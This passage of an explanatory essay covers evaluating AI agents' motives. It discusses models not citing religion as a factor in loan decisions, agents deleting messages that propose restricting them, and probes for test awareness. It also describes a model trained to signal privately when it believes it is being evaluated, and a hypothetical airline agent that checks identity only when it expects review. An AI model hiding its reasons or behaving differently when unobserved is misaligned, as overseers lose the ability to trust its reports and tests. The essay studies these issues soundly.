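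In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications, with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed between versions. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and decided in the other that good credit outweighed the same debt.

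The 12.4% needs careful interpretation because a decision can also flip by chance. A gap of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means that about 92 more decisions flipped in favor of the minority religion than against it. The published p-value implies roughly 350 flips in all, about 220 in favor and 130 against. If the 130 flips against and 130 of the flips in favor had nothing to do with religion, the model was right not to mention religion in those cases, and religion caused the remaining 90 or so. The model cited religion in about 44 of the 350 cases, so even if all 44 were among those 90, it left religion out of about half of them.

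Models sometimes do cite such factors. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They tabulated pairs of factor and model, and in 83% of the pairs they didn't flag, the factor had a significant effect and the model openly cited it.

A variant of the method inserts a hint at the start of a model's reasoning instead of in the prompt, so that the model continues as if it had written the hint itself. If the answer changes, researchers ask the model why. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserted hints can change a model's answer without the model acknowledging their influence when asked.

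These experiments identify deciding factors, but an evaluator worried about Run G also wants to know the agent's disposition. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) took a step toward identifying it in *Propensity Inference*, their work for UK AISI. They built 11 test environments in which an agent can do something its operators wouldn't want, such as deleting messages that suggest restricting it. They then switched 12 features of the environments on and off at random, in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models.

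Six of the twelve features in AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* were "strategic", meaning that they would matter to an agent pursuing its own goals, such as whether humans were monitoring it. The other six included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions not to do anything the operators would disapprove of. AISI found that strategic features explained roughly half of the changes in behavior, and between 30% and 70% for individual models. It notes that a different choice of features might have given a different split.

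The two most influential strategic features were giving the agent an explicit goal and implying that the humans' aims conflicted with the agent's. Each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behavior by about 1.5. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, the odds of misbehavior are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 1.5 raises the rate to about 14%.

AISI doesn't know why the conflict has this effect. The models might be pursuing their own goals against the humans, or the conflict might just draw their attention to the opportunity to delete something. Only the second explanation predicts that anything else that draws attention to the opportunity should have a similar effect, even if the agent has nothing to gain.

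For Run G, the airline could add the sentence "Nobody reviews these logs" to the instructions and see whether the agent still checks identity. If the agent skips the check more often, the airline has found that its checking depends on whether it expects review. If nothing changes, the airline has learned less, because the sentence may not have changed what the agent believed. An agent that suspects a test might even grow more suspicious when told that nobody is watching.

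### Looking inside the model

Directly observing whether a model has recognized a test would help. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers have searched these for a pattern that represents "this is a test".

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a simple detector called a linear probe. They gave each model 16 pairs of short prompts, where one prompt in each pair resembled "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Subtracting the activations and averaging over the pairs gives a direction

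v = average of (a(user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt))

where a(x) is the list of activations at the end of prompt x. A new prompt gets a score according to how far its activations lie along v. A low score means that the prompt looks like a test to the model.

The test used six open models and compared real conversations with questions from an honesty benchmark. Given one prompt from each group, the probe ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% by chance. At some layers it did worse than chance.

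A judge found no written sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty questions. For most of the models, the probe's score correlated with the judge's across prompts no better than a random direction's did. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations toward the "test" side while the models were writing, the models mentioned tests more often, so the probe's direction does influence what they write.

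A probe like this may be responding to style or subject, because benchmark questions differ from real conversations in those ways as well as in purpose. Even if a model represents that a prompt looks like a test, it need not act on that. In Run A, the agent might recognize the test and check identity anyway.

An evaluator could test for use by pushing the agent's activations toward "real user" and watching what it does. Donnelly and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind, in which researchers trained a model to add a particular type of annotation to its code only during evaluations. When they pushed its activations toward deployment, it added the annotation less often. The airline would want to run a similar test on the agent in Run G, but those researchers had planted the behavior themselves and knew what to look for.

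To find out whether a detector works, researchers need cases where they know that a model has recognized a test without mentioning it. A model's writing is a poor guide to what it has recognized. In the UK AISI comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 identified more evaluations than Opus 4.5 when asked, but mentioned them spontaneously in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model to supply the missing labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention evaluations or the sign in its reasoning.

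When the model was told in a prompt that it belonged to the fictional family, it used the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of its answers to real users' messages. Telling it that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate to 62.1% for real users' messages, and from 5.0% to 94.3% for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

They then tested three kinds of detector on the model's activations from before the sign appeared: ten linear probes, 22 readings from a tool that translates activations into likely words, and a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently predicted the sign better than chance.

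This result is discouraging because Donnelly and colleagues consider their test easy, with a model that relies on conspicuous cues. But the sign isn't a perfect label either. In 14.0% of its responses to HarmBench, the original model wrote that somebody might be evaluating it, while the trained model, with no special prompt, never used the sign there. It seems to use the sign mainly for questions that look like an exam. A detector that picks up a vaguer suspicion could therefore disagree with the sign and still be right.

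It's also unclear how much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on their answers. So with a reliable detector, the airline would know which passed tests to treat with caution, but not what the agent would have done if it hadn't recognized the test.

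### When performance is enough

A contract requires performance, whatever the motive. The courier in Meyer's example has to deliver the client's package within four hours but doesn't have to enjoy the work. Kant's shopkeeper gave the child the right change, and the customer in Run G got the right cancellation after a proper identity check. Motives are so hard to establish that an evaluator who fails runs over suspected motives will also fail many good runs.

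A manager at the airline who read the log of Run G might see nothing wrong, and in many settings the manager would be right. If a gate prevents the agent from using the cancellation tool before the identity check, it doesn't matter whether the agent would have liked to skip the check. The airline could also keep reading every log indefinitely. The agent might then behave well whatever its reasons, just as a shopkeeper who is fair only out of self-interest may charge fair prices all his life in a small town where everybody talks.

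Reasons start to matter when the airline needs to predict what the agent will do in untested conditions. Suppose the airline handles 3,000 cancellations a night and stops reviewing the night logs to save money. If the agent in Run G learns of this, it may cancel all 3,000 bookings a night without checking who is asking, whereas the agent in Run A would still check. Because the two agents have identical test records, the airline could not foresee this from the records alone and would need to know which agent it had.

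The contract supports this concern because it covers every run that satisfies the precondition, whether or not anybody reads the log. Run G fulfills the contract, but the agent doesn't, because some of its other possible runs would break the contract. In the language of hyperproperties, the fault is in the set of the agent's possible runs and not in any trace the airline has.

The right reason also depends on what the airline wants the agent to do in untested cases. An agent that checks identity only because the policy says so will stop checking if someone deletes that line by mistake. An agent that checks to protect customers will probably continue, but it might skip the check when it is sure the customer is genuine. Neither reason guarantees good results, because an agent can act for the right reason and still make a mistake.

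The airline can avoid this question for identity checks by installing the gate, but not for what the agent tells customers, such as whether a ticket is refundable. If nobody reviews those statements, the airline is relying on the agent's disposition, and most of its evidence about that disposition comes from conversations the agent may have recognized as tests.
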